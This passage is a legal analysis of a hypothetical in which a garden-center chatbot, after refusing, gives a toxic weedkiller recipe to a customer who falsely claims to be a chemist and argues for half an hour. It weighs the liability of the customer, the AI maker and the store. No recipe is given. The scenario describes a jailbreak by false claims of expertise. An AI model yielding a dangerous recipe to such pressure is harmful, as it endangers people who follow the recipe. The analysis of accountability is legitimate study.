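In a hypothetical case, a garden center uses an AI maker's model to run a chatbot on its website. A customer asks how to make a weedkiller stronger than anything in the store, and the chatbot refuses because the mixture would give off a toxic gas. He claims to be a licensed chemist and argues for half an hour, until the chatbot gives him a recipe. He posts the recipe on a gardening forum without mentioning the gas, and a reader who follows it ends up in the hospital.

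The customer is most to blame, since he learned of the danger from the refusal and left it out. The reader has a strong negligence claim against him, though he may not be able to pay her bills.

Suppose the maker had tested the model properly and did not know that a false claim of expertise would bypass this refusal. Her negligence claim against the maker is weak, because the maker can point to its testing, the customer's lies and his decision to publish. Under strict liability, she wouldn't have to prove carelessness, but she would have to persuade a court that the chatbot is a product and that a defect in it, rather than an idea in a forum post, hurt her. Section 230 probably wouldn't protect the maker if the court followed *Bouck*, since the model composed the recipe. The garden center is in much the same position, unless it had instructed the chatbot to trust customers who say they are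 experts.

Now suppose that a tester had told the maker three months earlier that posing as a chemist usually worked, and the maker had done nothing. The customer's lie would no longer be a surprise, and a jury could readily find the maker careless for not acting. If the maker had also kept the report from the garden center, the reader could add a claim for failure to warn. She might even win punitive damages. Rinkerman noted that courts have awarded these against companies that knew of a danger and did not warn users. The maker would now be morally to blame too, though the customer would be no less so. It would still not be an accomplice, because it never wanted anyone to make the gas.

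The answer depends on what "knew" means. Every AI maker knows that some prompt will defeat its guardrails, and if that were enough, it would be at fault for every jailbreak. A report of a specific weakness is different, provided that the maker could reasonably have fixed it. The maker might reply that a stricter rule would have turned away real chemists. That would be a respectable defense if it had measured that effect before deciding to leave the weakness alone, but a poor one if it thought of the chemists only after the reader sued.
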